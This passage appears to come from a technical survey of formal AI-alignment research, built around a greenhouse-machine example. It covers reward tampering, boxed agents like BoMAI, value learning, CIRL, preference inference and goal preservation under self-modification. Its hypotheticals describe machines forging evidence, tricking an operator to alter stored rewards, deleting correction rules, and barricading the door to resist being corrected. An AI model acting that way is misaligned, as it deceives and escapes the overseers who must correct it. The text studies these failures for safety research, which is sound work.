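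The model itself can be wrong too. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading (tampering with one's own reward). That is true of errors like this one, but a model can be excellent for almost every practical purpose and still contain nothing that corresponds to what the grower means by a good tomato.

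### Short episodes in a sealed room

Another approach keeps the reward but changes what the agent can gain by interfering with it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types in observations and rewards.

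BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time its words can affect anything outside, it can earn no more reward for that episode. It therefore seems to have nothing to gain from power over the outside world.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter point out a gap in this reasoning. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, which somebody could alter later. BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually changes the stored numbers. If nobody has tampered with the memory, BoMAI's data fit equally well with the hypothesis that the reward is what the operator gives and the hypothesis that it is what the computer has stored. This is the same problem as in the example of the plants and the sensor, and the room was built to avoid it.

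*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) addresses this problem by changing BoMAI's prior to penalise each hypothesis for the working memory it needs during an episode. A hypothesis about tampering must track the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. The longer version of the paper proves that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will very probably eventually settle on hypotheses under which it gains nothing by affecting the outside world.

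The theorem assumes that no information can leave the room while the door is closed and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's hypotheses, and that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. There is a little evidence for this last assumption. Among better-than-median agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory, though those environments were nothing like a world with people in it.

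The theorem also covers only the long run. For the early episodes, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue informally that BoMAI will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

BoMAI can be unambitious without being helpful, because it earns reward for answers that convince the operator, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer. If the grower asks for a watering plan, they have to reward it before trying it, because trying it means opening the door. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter accept this limitation because, they argue, people can recover from a bad answer, learn from it and ask again, which would be impossible after a takeover. That is an advantage if the room works as intended, but BoMAI can't do any job that requires acting in the world for longer than an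 episode.

### General utility functions and missing predictions

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let the designer replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function on histories, partly because alignment may call for a utility function that users can specify. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time on day $t$ gives utility $1 - 1/t$, it is always better to wait another day, but an agent that always waits gets zero utility.

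A designer who replaces AIXI's reward with a general utility function has to decide how much a history that stops is worth. Such histories arise because some programs in the universal prior stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. In the standard formula, the missing probability contributes no reward, which has the same effect as the agent dying and receiving 0 from then on.

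Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, and these weights add up to 1, so the safe policy of always choosing action 1 scores 1. If the missing probability counts as death, the risky policy of always choosing action 2 scores

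$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

where one factor of $2^{-t}$ is the weight and the other is the chance that the agent is still going.

Another option is to normalise, which means ignoring the programs that have stopped and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. The agent then expects a 2 at every step, and the risky policy scores 2. (Wyeth and Hutter don't give this figure. It is the author's own calculation from their numbers.)

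A further option is to treat the missing probability as ignorance and assume the worst. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step, so this option is less cautious than it sounds. The risky policy then scores 4/3, again by the author's own calculation. Wyeth and Hutter say only that the score is above 2/3.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy | Better policy |
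|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Normalised away | 1 | 2 | Risky |

The environment and the rewards are the same in every row. Suppose the greenhouse has a heater that doubles the harvest but might start a fire that destroys the machine. Suppose also that the machine's hypotheses represent such a fire as the end of all percepts. If the designer normalises, the machine will plan as though the fire could not happen.

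The death reading is safer here, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. If every reward is negative, this reading also makes death the best outcome available, because the reward after death is 0. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of such agents.

Their definition works equally well for a utility function that counts sensor readings and one that counts tomatoes. The alignment assumption therefore rests on whoever writes the function instead of on the reward channel, and someone must also decide what value to give the end of a history. If the function is written using Hibbard's method, alignment depends on the match between a specification and a learned model. This improves on a sensor because the agent no longer gains by fooling itself, but somebody still has to describe a healthy plant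 well enough to exclude plastic ones. BoMAI needs no such description because the operator judges each answer. Its alignment depends instead on the operator's judgement, the walls of the room and a prior that favours hypotheses with small memories.

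## Agents that learn what to value

Hibbard's method requires the designer to specify a healthy plant before the machine has learned anything about plants. A value learner is an agent that works out its utility function from evidence, so the designer does not have to write one. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that such an agent choose the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{h} P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\sum_{u} P_2(u \mid h)\,u(h)$$

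Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far, $h$ is a complete history that might follow, and $u$ is one candidate utility function. $P_1$ is the agent's belief about how likely $h$ is if it takes action $a$. $P_2$ is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function, given everything that happens in $h$. The forum discussion *Value Learners and Wireheading* explains that the agent judges each possible future by the beliefs about utility it would hold if that future happened.

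Suppose the grower wants either tomatoes or cress, and the greenhouse machine assigns tomatoes a probability of 0.9. It can grow 100 kg of tomatoes or 200 kg of cress, and each candidate utility function counts the kilograms of one crop. Without further evidence, growing tomatoes has an expected utility of 90 and growing cress has an expected utility of 20. If the machine first asks the grower and gets an honest answer, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110, so it will ask even though nobody rewards it for asking.

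The machine could also forge a note from the grower requesting cress. This plan scores 200 if $P_2$ treats every note as genuine, because the machine would then be certain that cress was right, but only 20 if $P_2$ treats a forged note as no evidence. The history includes the machine's own actions, so $P_2$ can in principle distinguish forged notes from real ones, but the designer has to write a $P_2$ that accounts for every way of faking evidence, much as they would have to list every way of touching the sensor.

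The formula also adds numbers from different utility functions, so they need a common scale. If the designer measured cress in grams, the cress function would rank futures as before, but growing cress without asking would score 20,000. A machine that could not ask would then grow cress, despite being 90% sure that the grower wanted tomatoes.

### Reward as evidence

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when a value learner has an incentive to steer its own learning. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) adapts one of Armstrong's principles to remove this incentive from an agent that treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function.

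In their model, a person sees the state of the world and gives a reward equal to its true utility, but the agent may receive a different reward if it has tampered with its sensor. The agent has two sets of beliefs, $B$ and $C$. $B$ predicts which state each action leads to and which reward the sensor will then deliver. $C$ starts as a prior over utility functions and predicts the reward the person would give. After receiving a reward, the agent discards every utility function that assigns the current state a value different from that reward.

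This alone does not prevent tampering. Every remaining utility function assigns the current state exactly the reward the agent received, so the agent's expected utility always equals its expected reward. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent with two candidate utility functions. The true one, which has probability 2/3, assigns −1 to losing, while the other assigns 1. Both assign 0 to a neutral outcome. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1, which rules out the true function. It values this plan at 1, so it prefers it to the neutral outcome.

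Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if, in every state $s$ it might lead to, the two sets of beliefs agree about every possible reward $r$:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

If the chess agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, $B$ gives that reward a probability of 1 and $C$ gives it only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the plan. For any permitted action, the agent's later beliefs about utility, averaged over the rewards it might receive, equal its present beliefs. The value of an action then simplifies to

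$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by choosing convenient evidence. By this formula, losing scores −1/3.

The agent can still learn under this constraint. Everitt and Hutter compare it to someone looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change that person's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering would be like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes. In a small simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate functions, an ordinary reward maximiser always tampered with its sensor to get the highest reward reading. Under most settings, the constraint limited the value learner to states where its sensor was intact.

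The constraint works only if $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states in which the sensor certainly works and calculating $C$ from $B$ there. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough. They leave open how to do this reliably for richer sets of utility functions, and their theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. (For longer tasks, an agent that always optimised its current estimate of utility would have a reason to stop itself learning.)

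The model also assumes that the person's reward equals the true utility of the state. If the grower mistakes plastic plants for real ones and gives them a reward of 1, the machine will learn that plastic plants are valuable. The constraint will not prevent this because the sensor accurately delivered what the grower sent.

### Learning from what people do

A machine could also learn by watching the grower work. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot should not adopt the inferred reward function as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it should bring them coffee, not want coffee itself. They also note that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make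 it.

They instead describe a game between a person and a robot. The person knows a parameter θ that determines the reward function. The robot has only a prior over θ, and the person knows that prior. The two see each other's actions and receive the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, but the robot initially treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and expects the person to maximise immediate reward.

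| The person makes | Worth now | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Worth later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 |

The person does better by giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. So when the robot assumes that people act as if they were alone, they have a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated people and 500 random reward functions. Robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that only maximised reward.

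They also varied how rational the robot expected the person to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching the person, and one that expects perfect behaviour has trouble because many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The robot did best when it expected something in between. Someone has to choose this setting, which determines how the robot infers preferences from behaviour.

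The best pair of policies in this game also assumes that the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a faster way to solve the game and relaxes the assumption that the person is rational, but the robot still needs a model of how the person chooses. The person must also already know θ, so the game does not cover a grower who hasn't decided between tomatoes and cress.

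### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can supply that model. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

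Consider two growers. One wants healthy plants and always picks the action with the highest value. The other wants dead plants but plans perfectly backwards, always picking the action with the lowest value:

| Grower | Value of watering | Value of not watering | Picks | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants healthy plants, rational | 1 | −1 | Highest | Water |
| Wants dead plants, anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Lowest | Water |

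Reversing all the values and then picking the lowest always gives the same action as picking the highest original value, so the two growers behave identically in every possible situation. But a helpful machine would tend the plants for the first grower and kill them for the second.

More observation resolves some other ambiguities. If a person is known to act optimally, watching them in enough different environments can narrow down what they want. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) proves that ideal environments for learning a reward function exist in its setting. But no environment can distinguish the two growers. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward.

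A prior that favours simple explanations gives little reason to reject the anti-rational grower, even though the hypothesis is bizarre. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a program that describes the first grower into one that describes the anti-rational grower, so the two are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language.

Other bad explanations may be even simpler than the truth. The grower might want nothing and act purely from habit, or might want only to perform the actions they do perform. Either explanation needs little more than a description of the grower's behaviour, which every correct explanation must also determine. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. It might have to include, for example, the fact that irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for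 goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the bad explanations are close to the simplest possible. They conjecture that the sensible one is more complex, and give informal arguments for this. Both claims depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could encode the right answer as a single 0. As with AIXI's reference machine, nobody has a good definition of a reasonable language. Penalising long running times as well as long programs does not solve the problem.

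### Which extra assumptions would be enough

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. The assumption that people usually get closer to what they want would exclude the anti-rational grower, but it would not settle whether a grower who waters twice a day likes wet soil or is making a mistake.

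An observer can learn more about a person's goals from how they decide. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer could tell them apart by checking whether the algorithm in her head was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. To do this, they would need to know which parts of her brain represent cards and which represent Bob, and that requires another assumption about meaning.

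*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that a machine infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. This is possible because people want many things as a means to something more basic. If the grower wants healthy plants in order to eat, the machine can predict that they would also want a cheaper way to get the same food. Such inferences could help a great deal in situations the machine has never observed. But they do not distinguish the two growers, because someone who wants to go hungry would have a matching reason to want dead plants. The proposal excludes such a person by treating actions as attempts to realise values, which is a normative assumption.

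### A person with unlimited time to think

People could also be left to sort out their own mistakes. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a precise form to an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which the designer specifies a process for deciding what is good instead of specifying the answer. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the utility of a world as how good Christiano would judge it to be after idealised reflection. Roughly,

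$$U(w) = \text{the score that } H \text{ would give } w \text{ after deliberating in } E$$

where $w$ is a world, $H$ is a precise description of a person, such as an emulation of their brain, and $E$ is a hypothetical environment with ample time and computing power. The AI does not have to run the deliberation. It needs to reason about the likely result, and it could learn a lot about that by asking real people.

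The definition presupposes that $H$ describes the person accurately, that their deliberation reaches an answer, and that other people could accept that answer. The definition also assumes that thinking for a very long time in the environment $E$ improves a person's judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values vary with the order of the questions, and that arguments can change their minds about what is rational. Two reasonable-looking environments might therefore produce different utility functions.

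The AI must also predict the result well, even though nobody can check the answer. If it reasons with a universal prior, the malign-prior argument applies here too. A commenter on Christiano's post *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* worried that the AI might influence the hypothetical person into choosing a goal that is easy to achieve. One reply is that the deliberation should take no input from the AI, but this works only if the person does not decide to simulate or consult the AI.

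Christiano claimed only that the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. A goal defined as a sum of sensor readings does not meet even the low standard of avoiding obviously terrible consequences.

### Errors that data can correct

An agent that infers its utility function needs a prior over candidate functions and a model of how the evidence depends on them. The prior is probably easier to get right than a finished utility function, because data can correct it. Suppose the grower picks a seedling each day and chooses the crop they prefer 80% of the time. The machine initially assigns a 99% probability to the grower preferring cress. If the grower picks tomatoes on 8 of the first 10 days, the odds that they prefer tomatoes rise by a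 factor of $4^6$, or 4,096, which brings the probability to about 98%.

Data cannot correct the model in the same way. If the machine assumes that the grower chooses their preferred crop only 20% of the time, the same ten days will lower its confidence that the grower prefers tomatoes from 99% to about 2%. More days will make it even more confident in the wrong answer.

Real errors would be less extreme, but they can mislead the machine in the same way. If the grower waters too much every day because of a false belief about roots, a machine that treats mistakes as random noise will conclude that the grower likes wet soil. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes of this kind distort the inference. Designers can test whether a model predicts behaviour, but a model can predict it perfectly and still be wrong about preferences, as the two growers show.

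The list of candidate functions can also be too short. If none of them distinguishes living plants from plastic ones, no evidence will teach the machine the difference. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* discusses open problems in learning values from labelled examples, and Everitt and Hutter list three problems that they have not shown their agent avoids. The agent might draw unforeseen conclusions from its evidence, fail to find the things people value in its own model of the world, or resist correction.

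Language models may make parts of this easier. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that nobody can specify a complete utility function, because real decisions depend on too many interacting variables, but that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. That text includes many remarks like "I overwatered them again", which identify mistakes in a way that behaviour alone does not. But writing is behaviour too, and people sometimes write things to impress others or because they misunderstand themselves. A designer who relies on text therefore has to assume that such remarks are mostly sincere and accurate. This seems much safer than assuming that any particular description of a healthy plant is right, though no theorem establishes how accurate the remarks need to be. Heylighen thinks the real alignment challenge is getting models to apply human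 values intelligently once they have learned them.

A machine could infer the grower's main goal correctly and still override the grower's other wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, and admit that their model does not yet capture ideas like self-determination. If the machine infers that the grower wants healthy plants but keeps overwatering them, it has a reason to lock the grower out, unless its candidate functions also give weight to the grower's wish to run the greenhouse.

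## Agents that can rewrite their own policy or utility function

A machine that can work out how to lock the grower out of the greenhouse might also work out how to change its own program. It could then replace its goal, whether its designers wrote that goal or had the machine infer it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that wants healthy plants ranks its possible futures by how many healthy plants they contain. There would probably be fewer if a later version of the agent wanted something else, so the agent has a reason to keep its current goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates the same argument with an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them.

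The argument that a self-modifying agent will preserve its goal assumes that the agent foresees what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues built a formal model in which either assumption can fail, and proved that goal preservation depends on both.

### Two kinds of rewrite

In the standard model, an action affects only the environment. Everitt and colleagues split each action into a world action $\check a_t$, such as watering, and a choice about what the agent will be at the next step. In their model of policy modification, the agent chooses its next policy. In their model of utility modification, it chooses its next utility function and then acts optimally for that function:

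$$a_t = (\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad a_t = (\check a_t,\ u_{t+1})$$

An agent that chooses its present policy or utility function again has not modified itself. (An agent can choose only policies that have names, such as programs. Each policy also says which policy to choose next, and a set containing every such policy would have to be larger than itself.)

Self-modification in this sense includes accidents. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy. Ordinary learning does not count, because a policy already specifies what the agent will do after every possible history, including those in which it learns something.

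Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's abilities by letting it change itself in any way at any time. If an agent with that much freedom doesn't change its goal, an agent with less freedom won't either.

### Whose goal, and whose actions

To value a rewrite, the agent needs a utility function to judge later steps and a prediction of who will be choosing the actions by then. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. At the first step, they are:

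$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u_{1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u_{1}(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $u_1$ is the agent's first utility function, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it has chosen by the end of step $k$. The average $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ assumes that the present policy will choose every later action, even if the agent replaces that policy. The average $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ assumes that each new policy takes over as soon as the agent chooses it, which is what really happens.

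Suppose the greenhouse machine's first goal is to get 1s from the sensor, which it cannot reach for now, and that γ is 0.9. Tending the plants earns an expected 0.8 a day, which adds up to 8. The machine could instead tend the plants today and rewrite its goal to "always 1", a function that gives every history the highest possible utility. Its new version would have no reason to tend anything. If it stops, and the sensor sends 0s from tomorrow, the three agents value the options like this:

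| Agent | Judges later days by | Expects later actions from | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new goal | The present policy | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The first goal | The present policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The first goal | The new policy | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic machine rewrites its goal because the new goal will give it a 1 every day. The ignorant machine values both options equally because it expects to go on tending the plants either way. The realistic machine keeps its goal because it predicts that its new version will neglect the plants, and by the original goal that future is worth only the 0.8 it earns today.

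### The three theorems

For a hedonistic agent, always rewriting the goal to "always 1" is an optimal policy (Theorem 14). Utility is at most 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one is worth exactly that. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later actions, so foresight alone does not protect the goal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1. The agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy that utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care about being shut down.

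By Theorem 15, the value an ignorant agent expects does not depend on how it rewrites itself. The agent predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions after any rewrite, so it expects the same percepts and utilities. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore leave itself unchanged or turn itself into a destructive program. Designers who think of an agent as separate from its environment are likely to build this kind.

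For the realistic agent, Theorem 16 states that if the first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will act just as well by the first goal:

$$Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept. The agent assigns every percept a probability above zero, so adopting this successor has strictly lower expected utility than keeping $\pi_1$. An optimal agent will therefore not adopt it, and the proof repeats this reasoning at each later step.

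The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices lead to. It therefore allows a successor that never skips the morning watering to contain an instruction to smash the windows if it ever does. If a fault outside the model made it miss a morning, the theorem would give the grower no protection.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they measure performance by the initial utility function, which is also the one these agents maximise. They also prove that every optimal policy is safe in this sense, however the agent breaks ties. But this is not a theory of self-improvement, because the agent starts out optimal and no rewrite can improve it.

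### A preserved goal can still be the wrong one

If the machine can reach the sensor, putting up the photograph brings a 1 every day, which is worth 10 by the first goal, against 8 for tending the plants. The realistic machine puts up the photograph, keeps its goal and lets the plants die. The hedonistic machine also gets 10, but by changing its goal instead of putting up the photograph.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote. Their theorem shows that the chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but the agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Ring and Orseau had noted that the Gödel machine's proofs would not stop an agent from using the delusion box either.

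Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the first utility function and state the alignment assumption in half a sentence, "tacitly assuming that $u_1$ properly captures what we want from the agent". The theorem then shows that the agent will not drift away from that function. They acknowledge that safety against self-modification is little comfort if the function is bad.

Omohundro proposed giving a chess robot the goal of actually winning games instead of increasing an internal count of wins. Hibbard's model-based utility functions serve the same purpose, but leave open whether an agent would rewrite them.

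Hibbard's Proposition 4, from 2012, states that an agent will not change its policy if the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better now, it would also have to be strictly better after some next percept, but the agent's own policy already picks the best option there.

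Everitt and colleagues point out that this establishes only that one optimal policy never rewrites itself. That is true even of ignorant agents, since an agent that is indifferent between its options will stay as it is if ties are broken in favor of not self-modifying. Theorem 16 does not need this tie-breaking rule.

### Rewrites with side effects

All these results assume modification independence, which means that two histories that differ only in the agent's rewrites have the same utility and the same probabilities for the next percept. A rewrite therefore matters only through the actions it leads to. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It also excludes most known exceptions to goal preservation.

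Omohundro lists three exceptions to the assumption that an agent will preserve its utility function. An agent might have a utility function that rewards it for having a different one. It might delete parts of its goal to free up storage. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show this to an opponent to deter an attack. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a more cooperative example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it.

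Suppose a seed merchant can read the greenhouse machine's program and sells the best seed only to machines that want to pay their debts. If better seed raises the daily average from 0.8 to 0.9, adopting that desire scores 9 by the first goal instead of 8. The realistic machine will rewrite its goal, but only because doing so scores higher by the first goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximiser that faces a similar choice when a more powerful AI orders it to care about ecosystems instead. It would have to work out whether obeying or refusing leads to more paperclips.

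In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) had already studied agents whose environment can read their code but not change it. They used the "Simpleton Gambit" to ask whether such agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could otherwise get, if it makes itself unable to do anything but a default action.

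Suppose the greenhouse machine is offered a sensor that will send 1s forever if the machine changes its program to one that does nothing. A realistic machine whose goal is to collect 1s will accept, because accepting is worth 10 and refusing is worth 8. If the offer might be false, and the machine would then get nothing, it should accept only if it is more than 80% sure the offer is real. Orseau and Ring found that an agent able to change its own code becomes "mortal", since it can turn itself into something that no longer optimises its utility. In the gambit, it may do so because accepting has higher expected utility.

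### Small errors in choosing

Theorem 16 also needs an agent that always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the first policy can fall short of the best by up to ε. They proved that the expected loss from step $t$ onwards, measured at step $t$, can then grow to

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

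With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the greenhouse machine could adopt a program on day 1 that tends the plants for 42 days and then neglects them for good. Discounting shrinks the loss on day 1 to 8 × 0.9⁴², or about 0.096, which is within the permitted error, but on day 43 the loss is the full 8. A machine that cannot rewrite itself, and stays within 0.1 of the best every day, could not neglect the plants this way. The bound reaches its maximum of 10 on day 45, and making the machine ten times as accurate on day 1 delays this only to day 67.

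This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will get this bad. They also note that there is no problem if people really care as little about day 43 as the discount factor implies. But designers often discount for convenience, for example because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and the discount factor can then understate how much the grower cares about having food in six weeks.

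Errors in the goal or the beliefs are less of a problem, because an agent that optimises perfectly has no reason to make them worse. If the utility function is never off by more than ε at any step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With an error of 0.05, the greenhouse machine therefore loses at most 1 out of 10, however many times it rewrites itself. But the error must stay within ε in every possible history, including those where the photograph is up and the plants are dead. The sensor's reading is then off by 1, which raises the bound to 20. The machine cannot lose more than 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

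### What goal preservation costs

Everitt and colleagues list three drawbacks of realistic agents, one of which concerns exploration. With γ = 0.9, the machine that waters at six every morning assigns a value of 1 to keeping its habit and 0.1 to deviating. If its designers add a component that makes it try other times, the machine will calculate that each experiment loses 0.9 in value, and will delete the component if it can. Thompson sampling would therefore help only if the machine left it running.

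A realistic agent may also prevent itself from learning what people want. Suppose the agent's utility function counts kilograms of tomatoes, and a separate rule replaces it with one that counts cress if the grower asks for cress. The agent can grow 100 kg of tomatoes and believes there is a 10% chance that the grower will ask. Under its current utility function, keeping the rule has an expected value of 90 and deleting it has a value of 100, so the agent deletes the rule.

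Dewey's value learner would not have this reason to delete anything. Its candidate functions and their probabilities together form a single utility function that never changes, so preserving that function also preserves the learning. Armstrong instead proposes an "indifferent" agent, which is compensated for whatever it loses when its values change. If the machine were credited with 100 whenever it switched to cress, keeping the rule and deleting it would both be worth 100. But the machine would then have no reason to protect the rule either, if doing so reduced its utility at all.

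The drawback that worries people most is resistance to correction. Suppose the designers gave the machine the goal of growing cress, and the grower is coming tomorrow to change the goal to growing tomatoes. If the machine tends its cress today and accepts the change, the result is worth 0.8 by its present goal. If it spends today barricading the door, it loses that 0.8, but if the barricade holds, it can grow cress from tomorrow onwards, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The barricade is worth trying even if it has only a 12% chance of holding.

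Theorem 16 does not prove this, because only the agent can change the goal in that model, but the resistance follows from the same way of judging the future. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes later work in which Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna found that judging the future by the current reward function can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward process. The same paper warns that an agent has an incentive to modify human enforcement that stands in the way of its goal. A single machine could therefore leave its goal alone and also stop the grower from changing it.

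It is less clear how far this applies to other systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to informal arguments that AI systems will resist being shut down. Even if survival helps with one goal, it may not help with an agent's final goals taken together, and the same is true of resisting correction. A machine that wants to grow cress, but cares more about letting the grower decide, will open the door, and goal preservation will then protect its respect for the grower's decisions. The designers would have to include that respect in the machine's initial utility function and describe it well enough that the machine could not satisfy it by, for example, persuading the grower to choose cress.

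A machine that accepts corrections may still lose the ability to learn from them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that self-modifying agents face a conflict between raising utility and remaining teachable. An agent with limited computing power can often pursue its present goal better by changing how it learns, including the range of hypotheses it considers. If it expands that range too far, it may no longer be able to generalise from a limited number of corrections. For example, if the grower told the machine ten times that it had overwatered a pot, it might learn only to give those ten pots less water.

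## Agents that are part of their environment

In the self-modification models, only the agent can change its program. A real greenhouse machine's program runs on a computer inside the greenhouse, where heat, damp and the grower can change it too.

AIXI is defined as an agent that computes its actions outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy, and compares it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such agents with embedded ones, which are smaller than their world, are made of the same kind of parts as the world, and have no fixed channels for input and output.

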